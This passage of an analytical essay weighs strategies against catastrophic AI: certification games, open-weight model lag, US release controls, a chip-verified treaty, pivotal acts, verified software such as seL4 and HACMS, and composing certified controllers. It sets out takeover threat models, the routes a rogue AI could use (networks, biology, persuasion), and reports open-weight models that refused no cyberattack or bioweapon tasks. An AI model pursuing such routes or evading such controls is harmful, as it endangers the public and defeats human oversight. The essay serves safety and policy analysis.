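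Dalrymple thought the research programme could change what rivals believed about these two numbers. In Dalrymple's chart, the rivals initially expect the restriction to last about 30 years and certified AI to retain 3% of the value. Both would then rather race than be safe together, because mutual safety has a payoff of only 0.23. A successful programme would persuade them that the restriction would last 13 years and certified AI would retain 6%. This would raise the payoff of mutual safety to 0.53, compared with 0.50 for defecting. Mutual safety would then be an equilibrium, but a small error in any of the assumptions could reverse that result.

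The assumption about sharing could also be wrong. If the player who lost to safe AI received only half of the winner's gains instead of 99%, mutual safety and defecting from it would each have a payoff of about 0.49. Both sides would have to make a believable promise to share, years before either knew who would win.

### What changed at ARIA

Ammann concentrated on making society more resilient because the prospects for international agreement had worsened. In the game, this corresponds to a fall in p. Research on certification can make mutual safety more attractive, but it doesn't show either player that the other will cooperate.

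ARIA's early plans for cooperation also had a gap, because they gave priority to Britain's allies over China, the main rival of the American AI companies. The 2024 thesis proposed joint workshops, research visits and shared safety information, particularly with countries exempt from a British security-clearance scheme for foreign researchers. Those countries include the United States and Japan but not China.

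ARIA had also given up the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk models from the public. Since then, Anthropic has offered its Mythos model, which is especially good at cybersecurity, only to a handful of partners, in April 2026, and OpenAI has limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the American government's request. The hypothesis has therefore held up better than ARIA's announcement suggests, at least for the strongest models from American companies. But the public can often get similar abilities a few months later from an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour (its weights). Nobody can recall downloaded weights the way a company can withdraw a model that customers use through its website.

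### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap by taking an open-weight model's test score and looking up when a public closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a general index of AI ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports both a general comparison and one for cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also compared cybersecurity skills, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

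| Comparison | Date | Lag behind the best public closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

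The best open-weight model in December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. It was only 64 days behind the best released models when its developer published the weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. The trend is unclear. AISI found a narrower gap in cybersecurity than the 6–10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026. These comparisons exclude models that companies keep private, so the full gap may be larger.

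Open-weight models also tend to have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or potentially dangerous biology. Even if a developer trains a model to refuse, users with the weights can retrain it. Epoch AI reports that a later version, GLM-5.3, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

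The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* quotes AISI calling open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The article also lists their benefits, such as privacy, lower costs and independence from a provider that could change the model or shut it down. These give many companies and governments a reason to oppose a ban.

Keeping a closed model from the public currently delays wide access to its abilities by perhaps three to seven months. In the game, the restriction lasts ten years. Even a single certification could take twelve months, and by then an open-weight model might match the best closed model from when the work began.

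### Release controls in the United States

In 2026 the American government began to control the release of frontier models, at first only by asking companies to cooperate. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an executive order under which companies could give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

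The government soon went further when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, as Anthropic and OpenAI had previously done themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

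The US rules for testing AI models remain unclear. The Trump administration finalised a testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*; *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

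These events show that a government can remove a frontier model from the market quickly, without new legislation. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected regulators to fail because they couldn't judge whether an AI project was safe. Officials can withdraw a model without understanding it, but they need to understand it to decide when to allow it back. A safety certificate could help them decide, but without published criteria, a developer can't know whether a certificate would affect the decision.

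The controls also have two large gaps. They mainly cover who may use a finished model, but a company could lose control of an AI during training or while using it for its own research. They leave out open-weight models, as the Japanese trade site Cloud Watch reported in August, so an American company with a closed model may have to wait while a Chinese competitor publishes its own model's weights. If the competitor isn't relying on the American release to make progress, a 30-day delay uses up about a third of a 93-day lead.

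### A treaty verified through chips

An international agreement could cover both gaps. In Dalrymple's game, inspections could make each player more confident that the other is choosing safe, and penalties could make mainstream less attractive. With winning the race valued at 1, a penalty of more than about 0.2 for choosing mainstream would make safe the better choice whatever the other player did. If the players believed the accident risk was only 20%, the penalty would have to exceed about 0.33.

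MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is among the most detailed proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times as many operations to train.

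To enforce the limits, the coalition would monitor AI chips. Frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive, and only a few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Intelligence agencies and police find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. The coalition tracks new chips from the factory, so that nobody can smuggle them to a secret project.
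3. Inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.

At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, which could allow more legitimate uses with fewer inspections. Outside monitored buildings, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

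Under this limit, if each H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. A single hidden group of chips is not much of a threat. But a hundred such groups, costing about $50 million in total, could reach 10²⁴ in two weeks if they could train one model over the internet without losing speed. In practice they would lose some speed, but inspectors would still have to look for small sites that work together.

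Better training methods are harder to control than computing power, and they let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run at the legal limit two years from now would match one nine times as large today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit some AI research, drawing on experience with nuclear and chemical weapons. Compliance with that ban would be much harder to verify than compliance with the computing limit, because a researcher can think of a better algorithm without using any monitored chips. The agreement also wouldn't remove the open-weight models that people already have.

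Safety proofs can't replace this monitoring, because a certificate covers only a system that someone has submitted. A country could submit a hundred certified controllers and keep an uncertified superintelligence in a secret data centre, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared systems. Rival countries could check one another's certificates to confirm that declared systems are safe. Dalrymple suggested doing this with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would keep the systems' workings secret but still takes a lot of computation.

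The draft agreement and the domain-by-domain plan are reasonably compatible. Small neural networks for controlling a grid would need far less training than the agreement allows, and engineers could keep using existing models to write proofs and would have much more time. However, if developers of certified systems needed a more capable general model, the agreement would stop them from training it, even inside a gatekeeper.

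The main obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign such an agreement. They also list its drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information during inspections, and some risk of authoritarian abuse. That last risk raises the question of who may legitimately enforce the agreement. A partial agreement wouldn't last long. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Raschka's figures suggest it could now take only three. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

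Countries might also restrain one another without a treaty. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a situation in which each government threatens to sabotage any rival project that gets too far ahead. This needs less cooperation than a treaty, but it works only if projects are secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt. A government could mistake ordinary research for an attempt at superintelligence and attack it. MIRI rates the risk of war in this situation as high.

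### Whether building first avoids the problem

The build-first plan doesn't require anyone's permission, but it is also vulnerable to unrestrained competitors until the team launches an AI that restrains them. Before launch, the team is in the position of a player who chooses "safe" while the other chooses "mainstream," and Dalrymple gives that player a 5% chance of winning the race.

With the game's other numbers, the team would need about a 37% chance of winning to do better than by joining the mainstream race. Even if its AI delivered the full benefits immediately, instead of after ten restricted years, it would need about 24%. Both thresholds assume that the team cares a great deal about who wins. A team that would be just as happy with somebody else's good AI could reasonably accept much worse odds, because it would lose nothing if a mainstream rival won, unless that rival's AI caused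 an accident. Its attempt would still be no more likely to succeed. Yudkowsky's attitude in 2004 was closer to this second team's, since he insisted that the programmers should have no special say in humanity's future.

A government could improve the odds by putting its best researchers and most of its chips into one secure project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers such a project in the United States, though without requiring a safety proof. To succeed, the project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid a war, avoid building a misaligned AI, turn its lead into control over everyone else, and prevent its own leaders from seizing power. MIRI expects such a project to limit misuse well, but sees high risks of losing control of the AI, of war, and of a permanently bad government.

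Adding a safety proof would reduce the first of these risks but could make staying ahead harder, because the proof takes time. The proof also might not reassure rivals. A government that believed it would also believe the AI was about to take control of every other AI project. If that government didn't trust the team's choice of goals, it would have a strong reason to steal the AI or sabotage the project before launch.

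The build-first team might need other developers to stay behind for only a few years, while the domain-by-domain plan needs them to hold back until the acute risk period ends. But supporters of certification can ask every developer to follow the same rules. The build-first team would find it harder to get other developers to agree, because it would be asking them to stop while it carried on.

A joint international project could make that request more credible, since the rivals would be members. MIRI's draft agreement goes further by barring everyone from building a superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

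## Whether hardened infrastructure could end the danger

If some developers can't be held back, the domain-by-domain plan could still prevent a catastrophe by making the world hard enough to attack that their dangerous AI can't cause one. Dalrymple wanted certified systems eventually to reduce humanity's vulnerability to rogue AI to an acceptable level, and Ammann's 2026 thesis relies more heavily on this kind of resilience. Yudkowsky argues that no such defence can be enough.

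### The claim that no weak pivotal act exists

A pivotal act ends the acute risk period by stopping others from building a catastrophic AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky claims that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning acts that could be performed by an AI too limited to do much harm even if its goals were wrong. He thinks an AI this limited can't stop other developers either. He gives the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe, but making one doesn't prevent a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

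He wasn't holding out for a proof. By 2022 he would have accepted an AI that could carry out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His argument has four premises:

1. More and more groups will be able to build a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky expects five others to have the ability within two years of the leader.
2. An AI that merely behaves safely does nothing about the AIs those groups build.
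3. People can't stop the other groups by any method they already understand, or they could do it now. The AI therefore has to do something that people couldn't have worked out for themselves.
4. An AI that can do this could also kill everyone. Its builders can't rehearse the act a thousand times, so its good behaviour has to carry over from safe training to a dangerous situation it has never been in.

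The claim about more and more groups looks right. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best public closed ones, which suggests that the time to harden infrastructure after the leader reaches a dangerous level could be much shorter than two years.

Whether a safe AI reduces the danger from other AIs depends on its job. A certified controller that orders medicine has no effect on a rival's AI, but an AI that helps secure the world's computers limits what the rival's AI can do. If that security prevented dangerous AIs from doing catastrophic damage, it wouldn't be necessary to stop other people from building them.

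The third premise is the most doubtful, because Yudkowsky's argument leaves out tasks that people understand but lack the labour to do. People already know how to prove that an important program is free of certain flaws, but they have done so for very few programs because the work takes so many specialists. An AI that writes proofs would supply that labour rather than a plan nobody understands, and a simple checker would catch its mistakes.

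Writing proofs also largely avoids the problem of rehearsal. An AI can practise on millions of programs, with a checker marking every attempt, and then do the same work on real ones. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew of an ability that developers could train cheaply and safely and then use to save the world. Developers can train an AI to verify software cheaply and safely, so the disagreement is about whether verified software would be enough to save the world. He would say that it isn't, because his examples of how an AI might win include paying or persuading people and using biology, neither of which requires a software flaw.

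### Many small steps

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, agreed in 2022 that no single weak act would be enough, but thought many institutions could together achieve the same outcome through what he called a pivotal process. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can physically disable equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. One company could impose this on the world, or many states and companies could each build part of it. Critch preferred the second approach because it wouldn't change the whole world at once. Whether or not it had the right to act, a company that planned to do this alone would also frighten its rivals into hurrying.

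Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less alarming only because it was vague. He asked how anyone would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He also asked whether "way more secure" included protection from faults in memory chips that let one program alter another's data, since a proof about software can't rule them out unless it also models the chip. Dividing the work among many institutions makes it less threatening, but doesn't reduce the work or guarantee that everyone will take part.

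Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture also included a pivotal process, which stakeholders would choose. Kolly and Segerie gave the examples of "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot". Both are much more powerful than a verified firewall, so Dalrymple's earlier plan was closer than ARIA's present work to Yudkowsky's view of what the task requires.

Christiano rejected the idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that well-behaved AI can reduce the danger in several ways, none of them decisive. It can speed up AI safety research, produce convincing demonstrations of the risk, and use up the "free energy" that a rogue AI would need to grow explosively. Insecure servers are an example of this free energy, because a rogue AI can't take them over if somebody has already secured them.

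He also expected AI to become useful for such work well before it became catastrophically dangerous, and thought Yudkowsky underrated how much easier it is to check work than to do it. Proofs are certainly much easier to check than to write. AI in 2026 finds software flaws and writes long formal proofs, and no AI has yet caused a global catastrophe. But AI has to become useful enough before it becomes dangerous, and gradual progress doesn't guarantee that order. If an AI could design a weapon a year before any AI could organise a defence against it, gradual progress would make the problem easier to see but wouldn't solve it.

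*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a position between the two. It argues for the phrase "AI defense system" over "pivotal act", because nobody knows what form a realistic defence would take, but it says the defence must have aligned AI capable enough to run it.

### The helicopter that attackers couldn't take over

The best evidence for hardening comes from HACMS, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 and other verified software on vehicles in the 2010s. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) report in *The HACMS program* that, at the start, professional attackers spent six weeks on several vehicles, with full access to their documentation and source code, and found serious weaknesses in every one. For instance, they could take control of a small quadcopter from its operator in mid-flight.

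The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out the memory errors behind many attacks. They proved that the new software ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks, again with the source code, and couldn't break in.

Real vehicles also contain programs that nobody is going to verify, so the next, harder test included some. The researchers installed seL4, the verified operating-system core, on the quadcopter and on a Boeing helicopter that can carry two pilots. In each vehicle, seL4 divided one computer into two compartments, one for the security-critical programs and one for an ordinary Linux system that ran a camera application. The attackers started with complete control of the Linux compartment. After six weeks, they hadn't escaped it or disrupted either vehicle. When they attacked from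 inside the quadcopter during a flight, they destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

In the last phase the researchers added a verified program that keeps the helicopter inside a permitted area. In a demonstration, malicious software could not make the helicopter leave, whether a disloyal mechanic loaded it or it came already installed on a camera.

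This is encouraging because the same design could confine an unverified general AI to one compartment of a computer, where it could reach other programs only through the channels its owner allows. But if one of those channels is a conversation with a person, the operating system can't detect whether the conversation is harmful.

### How much proof each line of code needs

seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000, or 48 lines of proof for each line of code. Writing the proof took 11 person-years, so each person dealt with roughly 900 lines of code a year. Fisher and colleagues add two person-years for designing and writing the program and nine for improving the proof tools. Their total of 22 is below the 27 that ARIA gives, probably because the two figures cover different stages of the work.

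Other programs needed less work. CompCert, a compiler that translates source code into instructions for a processor, took three person-years. This is partly because its specification is short, requiring only that the translated program do what the original does. Nobody can describe the correct behaviour of an operating-system core so briefly. A compiler also works in separate steps, so each step can have its own proof, while the parts of seL4 depend heavily on one another.

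The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code. At seL4's rate, a proof for all of it would take about 33,000 person-years, and probably far more, because proof effort has tended to grow faster than program size. AI could reduce that labor. The agents that formalized the classification of finite simple groups wrote as many lines as the whole seL4 proof every six or seven hours, though they had published arguments to follow, which don't exist for Linux.

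Fisher and colleagues advise developers to write a program and its proof together, since old code is much harder to verify. They also recommend concentrating on the parts that everything else depends on, rather than trying to verify everything. If those parts are sound, they can contain failures in the rest, as seL4 did with the camera application. This makes the task much smaller, but somebody still has to replace the old parts in every power station, hospital and telephone network that matters.

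### What the HACMS proofs left out

HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and its rules excluded attacks that needed physical access. An attacker could still jam the radio, since the proof covered only messages that reached the quadcopter. The Linux compartment stayed as vulnerable as before. Fisher and colleagues also concentrated on programming errors, so we can learn little from their results about weak passwords or authorised users who misuse a system.

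Researchers tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs, including a few in CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in such gaps, either in a part that nobody had verified yet or in the model of the hardware. The researchers found no errors in the verified middle of the compiler after about six years of processor time.

The HACMS attackers were human and had only six weeks at a time. An AI could make vastly more attempts, but no number of attempts can violate a correctly proven property if the proof's assumptions hold. A more capable attacker would look for a false assumption, such as a chip that doesn't behave as its model predicts. The proofs should therefore give more protection against a persistent attacker than against one that understands the hardware better than the defenders do.

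### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Most defenders in 2026 are using AI to find software flaws and repair them one at a time, rather than proving the software correct. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model for this purpose. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's count of at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July, and another 5,500 by October from scans of open-source software.

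Outsiders can follow the repairs only for the open-source part, where Anthropic publishes a list. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, checked the figures and found that Anthropic's dashboard also counts repairs by developers who never replied to the report, which raises the number of repairs to 629. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives the same two counts for early September, so they can be compared.

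| Anthropic's open-source findings | Early September | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Marked as fixed in the public list | 202 | 217 | 15 |
| Repaired, according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 | 208 |

Even on the more generous count, Anthropic added about 57 findings for every repair. Many of the findings may not be real flaws. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of them and considered 94.2% of those valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the developers responsible, who had repaired about 12% of them. That rate is low, but much higher than 217 out of 37,966, or about 0.6%.

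Human review is the bottleneck. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by October Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by hand, and had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to developers who asked for everything, leaving the checking to them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program used by a huge number of other programs, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports with the help of AI tools. Nineteen weren't security flaws, six were minor ones, and he had yet to settle the rest. Claude's severity ratings don't help much with prioritizing. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while developers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings.

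Large companies seem to be coping better, although outsiders can't count the repairs they make privately. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The backlog also hasn't led to many known attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. But today's criminals need only a few good flaws, so this is weaker evidence about an AI that could combine hundreds of minor ones.

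A repair isn't complete until users install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. The Hacker News notes that AI-written repairs can also add new flaws. A proof removes a whole class of flaws, including those no one has found. If developers replaced the most exposed components with verified ones, they would have fewer flaws and fewer reports to sort through.

In his 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall for critical infrastructure. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals over dedicated wires, but many of those signals now cross the internet. A firewall is a good starting point because one component could protect much old equipment whose software the owners will never rewrite.

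### What verified systems can block

Verified software and hardware do most against attacks on computers and least against attacks on people.

| Route to a catastrophe | What verified systems can do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Rule out whole classes of flaws and confine an intruder to one compartment | Unverified programs, stolen passwords, hardware that doesn't match its model |
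| Takeover of control systems | Reject unauthorised commands and keep machines within set limits | Staff with valid credentials, false sensor readings, physical damage |
| Theft of a powerful AI model | Make it harder to copy the model over a network | Insiders, and models that anyone can already download |
| Persuasion and bribery | Confirm who sent a message, or require a second person's approval | People who have real authority and choose to help |
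| Biological attack | Protect laboratory equipment and order-screening systems from tampering | Suppliers that don't screen orders, and the spread of the disease |
| A rival's training run | Make devices that monitor chips harder to fool, where the rival has accepted them | Any run on computers the rival controls |

AI may be a better defence than proof against attacks that rely on persuasion. Anthropic reports that Mythos helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after somebody broke into a customer's email account and made deceptive phone calls. This fraud could have worked even if the bank's software had no flaws. Stopping it required noticing that the request was suspicious, and nobody has a specification for "suspicious" that a verifier could use.

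Protection against pathogens depends even less on software. Once one is spreading, the useful defences are early detection, vaccines, protective equipment and clean indoor air. Verified systems could help deliver these, for instance by keeping medicine supplies moving, but they can't themselves make people immune.

A rival's training run is the hardest case because the rival owns the computers. Even if perfect security elsewhere kept the new AI out of other people's systems, the rival could still build a better successor or put the AI in charge of its own factories and weapons.

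### What would have to be true for hardening to be enough

Blocking some of these routes protects more reliably against accidents than against an opponent that chooses among them. Suppose, for illustration, that a rogue AI has a 90% chance of success through computer networks, 60% through biology and 30% through persuasion, and that it picks the best route. If defenders close the networks completely, its chance falls only to 60%. To make the world safe, they would have to lower all three chances.

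Hardening helps more against less capable AIs, and against criminals who use AI but can do little except break into computers. It raises the ability an attacker needs, but while AI keeps improving, this only postpones the danger. Suppose good defences mean that a rogue AI must handle tasks ten times as long before it can cause a catastrophe. At the current doubling time for the length of tasks AI can handle, that gives defenders an extra year. Task length is a crude measure of the ability to attack, but any fixed defence can only delay a threat that keeps growing.

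Hardening could end the acute risk period only if defences kept pace with attackers for as long as anyone could build a dangerous AI. Defenders would also have to install their protections before the first such AI appeared, and the open-source repairs of 2026 are not a good sign for that. Finally, the attackers' AI would have to never get so far ahead that it found physical effects missing from everybody's models. Christiano has doubts about pivotal acts, but he agrees with Yudkowsky that humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm.

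Keeping up would also require the defenders to use very capable AI themselves. For software, they needn't trust the AI, because they can check its proofs. But they can't check this way whether it has correctly recognised a manipulative message or chosen the right response to an outbreak, so they would have to trust its judgement on those. People can safely give an untrusted AI some valuable defensive work, but the rest may need an AI powerful enough to be dangerous if its goals are wrong, which brings back much of Yudkowsky's dilemma.

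Hardening is therefore a poor substitute for restraint but a useful addition to it. If the world could withstand moderately capable rogue AIs, an agreement among developers could focus on the few projects able to build something stronger, and an occasional violation involving a weaker AI wouldn't be fatal.

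## Whether separately certified systems add up to a safe world

The domain-by-domain plan, including its hardened infrastructure, would put thousands of certified systems to work side by side. Even if every certificate were correct and governments kept dangerous unverified AI away, the certified systems could still cause a disaster together, because each certificate depends on assumptions about the system's surroundings, which include all the other systems.

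### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Suppose two neighbouring regions of a power grid each have a controller that keeps the voltage near normal. Write x for the first region's deviation from its normal voltage and y for the second's, and suppose that they change as follows:

dx/dt = −x + ay

dy/dt = −y + bx

In the first equation, −x is the controller's correction, which grows with the deviation. The term ay is the push from the other region, and a is the strength of the link. The second equation works the same way.

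To certify the first controller, an engineer might assume that the second region stays at its normal voltage, so y is zero. Then dx/dt = −x, and any deviation shrinks by 63% every second. The second controller passes the same test.

If the regions are now connected, with a and b both equal to 1.5, and both voltages start slightly too high by the same amount, then x equals y and dx/dt = −x + 1.5x = 0.5x. The deviation doubles about every 1.4 seconds and is nearly 150 times as large after ten seconds. Both controllers still behave as certified, but each receives a push from its neighbour that is larger than its own correction.

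For other positive values of a and b, the pair's stability depends on its eigenvalues, the rates at which its basic patterns of movement grow or shrink. These are −1 + √(ab) and −1 − √(ab), or +0.5 and −2.5 in the example. One positive eigenvalue is enough to make the pair unstable, and the first is positive whenever ab exceeds 1. Nobody can check this by examining one controller, because ab depends on the links in both directions.

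### Contracts between the controllers

An assume-guarantee contract states that a component will behave in a specified way as long as its surroundings meet specified conditions. The original certificates were contracts with an unrealistic assumption, that the neighbouring region never deviates. A more useful contract for the first controller would guarantee that x stays between −1 and 1 as long as y does. The second controller's contract would guarantee that y stays in that range as long as x does.

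With links of strength 1.5, neither controller can meet this guarantee, because when x and y are both 1, both rise at 0.5 per second. An engineer who tried to prove the contract would therefore find the problem before anyone connected the regions.

Suppose the engineer halves the signal that each region sends the other, so that a and b are 0.75. When x reaches 1, the neighbour can push it up by at most 0.75 per second while the correction pulls it down by 1, so x falls. Each promise relies on the other, but the argument isn't circular, because both regions start within their limits. The first region to leave its limits would have to do so while the other was still within its own, and the first region's contract rules that out. The pair is also stable now, because its larger eigenvalue is −0.25.

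Another repair leaves the links at full strength but caps the size of any signal at 2/3. The largest possible push is then 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, which the correction exactly cancels when x reaches 1. This works even if an unverified AI runs the other region and ignores its contract. The pair is safe but not stable, because small signals still pass at full strength and both voltages can drift to the edge of their limits and stay there.

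With either repair, a region that receives weaker signals from its neighbour may also receive less help in an emergency. But contracts save a lot of checking. A thousand systems form 499,500 pairs, and a problem may involve more than two systems at once. With contracts, engineers check each system against its own contract and then check that the contracts fit together. A company that replaces its controller only has to prove that the new one satisfies the old contract.

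### What researchers have proved about combinations

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis lists "global safety from local safety" as an open question. Participants at a December 2023 workshop had asked whether a construction from category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, could turn safety proofs for components into a safety proof for the whole.

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, use a version of that construction to answer part of the question. In their framework, a component has a set of safe states, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Certifying it takes two proofs:

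1. If the component is in a safe state and its input satisfies the assumption, its next state is also safe.
2. In every safe state, its output satisfies the guarantee.

Engineers then have to certify the wiring between the components. They prove that the components' guarantees, together with the whole system's assumptions about the outside world, imply every component's assumption. They also prove that these guarantees imply the whole system's guarantee. Capucci and Myers show that certified components joined by certified wiring always form a certified system, which can then be a component of a larger one.

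The method also extends to Lyapunov functions. A component's function normally falls as the component returns to balance, but inputs from other components may push it up by a limited amount. Each connection offsets some of the fall, so the combined proof works only if enough of it, called slack, is left. The two controllers have slack when the links are 0.75 and none when they are 1.5. Control engineers call this requirement a small-gain condition. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) uses such conditions to build one Lyapunov function for a large system out of functions for its parts.

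The result is still far from enough to certify a real grid. The worked Lyapunov example joins two systems in sequence, so the second never affects the first. The paper also covers only properties about staying in safe states or near equilibrium, and it leaves practical software to later work.

Learned controllers may be guaranteed safe only with some probability. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) split a long task into short ones, each of which requires the system to reach a target region while avoiding an unsafe one. For each short task, they train a neural network along with a certificate that assigns a non-negative number to every state. This number must be at most 1 at the start, fall on average at every step until the system reaches the target, and be at least some larger value, such as 100,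 throughout the unsafe region. Because the number falls on average, the chance that it ever climbs from 1 to 100, and so the chance that the system enters the unsafe region, is at most 1 in 100.

If the system must complete ten such tasks in a row, each with a guaranteed 99% chance of success, the guarantee for the whole sequence is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Žikelić and colleagues therefore proved a tighter limit for each task, so that longer sequences keep a useful guarantee. They tested the method on a simulated nine-room building with random disturbances.

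This method needs a bounded set of possible states and a known model of how the system moves, with no sudden jumps. It combines tasks that one controller does in sequence or chooses between, so it doesn't cover two companies' controllers acting on the same grid at the same moment. Ammann's 2026 thesis recommends both papers and lists "a library of composability results" among the programme's promised outputs, so ARIA regards the work on this question as unfinished.

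### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The panel, led by experts from two unaffected countries, found no single root cause. Some components did exactly what the rules required and others didn't, so the blackout is a useful test of how much certifying each component would have achieved.

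Equipment on a power grid exchanges reactive power, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce it, which raises the voltage.

That morning, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol, which stopped the swings but reduced the load on some lines. The voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range. Spain also has large coils, called shunt reactors, that absorb reactive power, but engineers switch them by hand. They had disconnected some while the voltage was low during the swings, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

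From 12:32 large solar and wind plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW, according to Power Magazine. The rules had these plants keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so as they produced less, they also absorbed less reactive power, even though the voltage was rising. At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Twenty seconds later the total loss had reached about 2,000 MW, roughly 8% of Spain's demand.

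Each disconnection protected local equipment from high voltage, but it also removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plant disconnected. As with the two controllers, each response was sensible locally but made the problem worse for its neighbours. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current connections to France and Morocco.

| Component | What its rules required | What happened |
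|---|---|---|
| Protocol against power swings | Stop the swings | It worked, and raised the voltage within permitted limits |
| Solar and wind plants | Keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to output | They complied, and absorbed less as their output fell |
| Conventional power stations | Match a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time | Some didn't comply |
| Protective equipment | Disconnect a plant at a set voltage | Many settings broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs |
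| Automatic power cuts to customers | Start when the grid is collapsing | They started but couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage |

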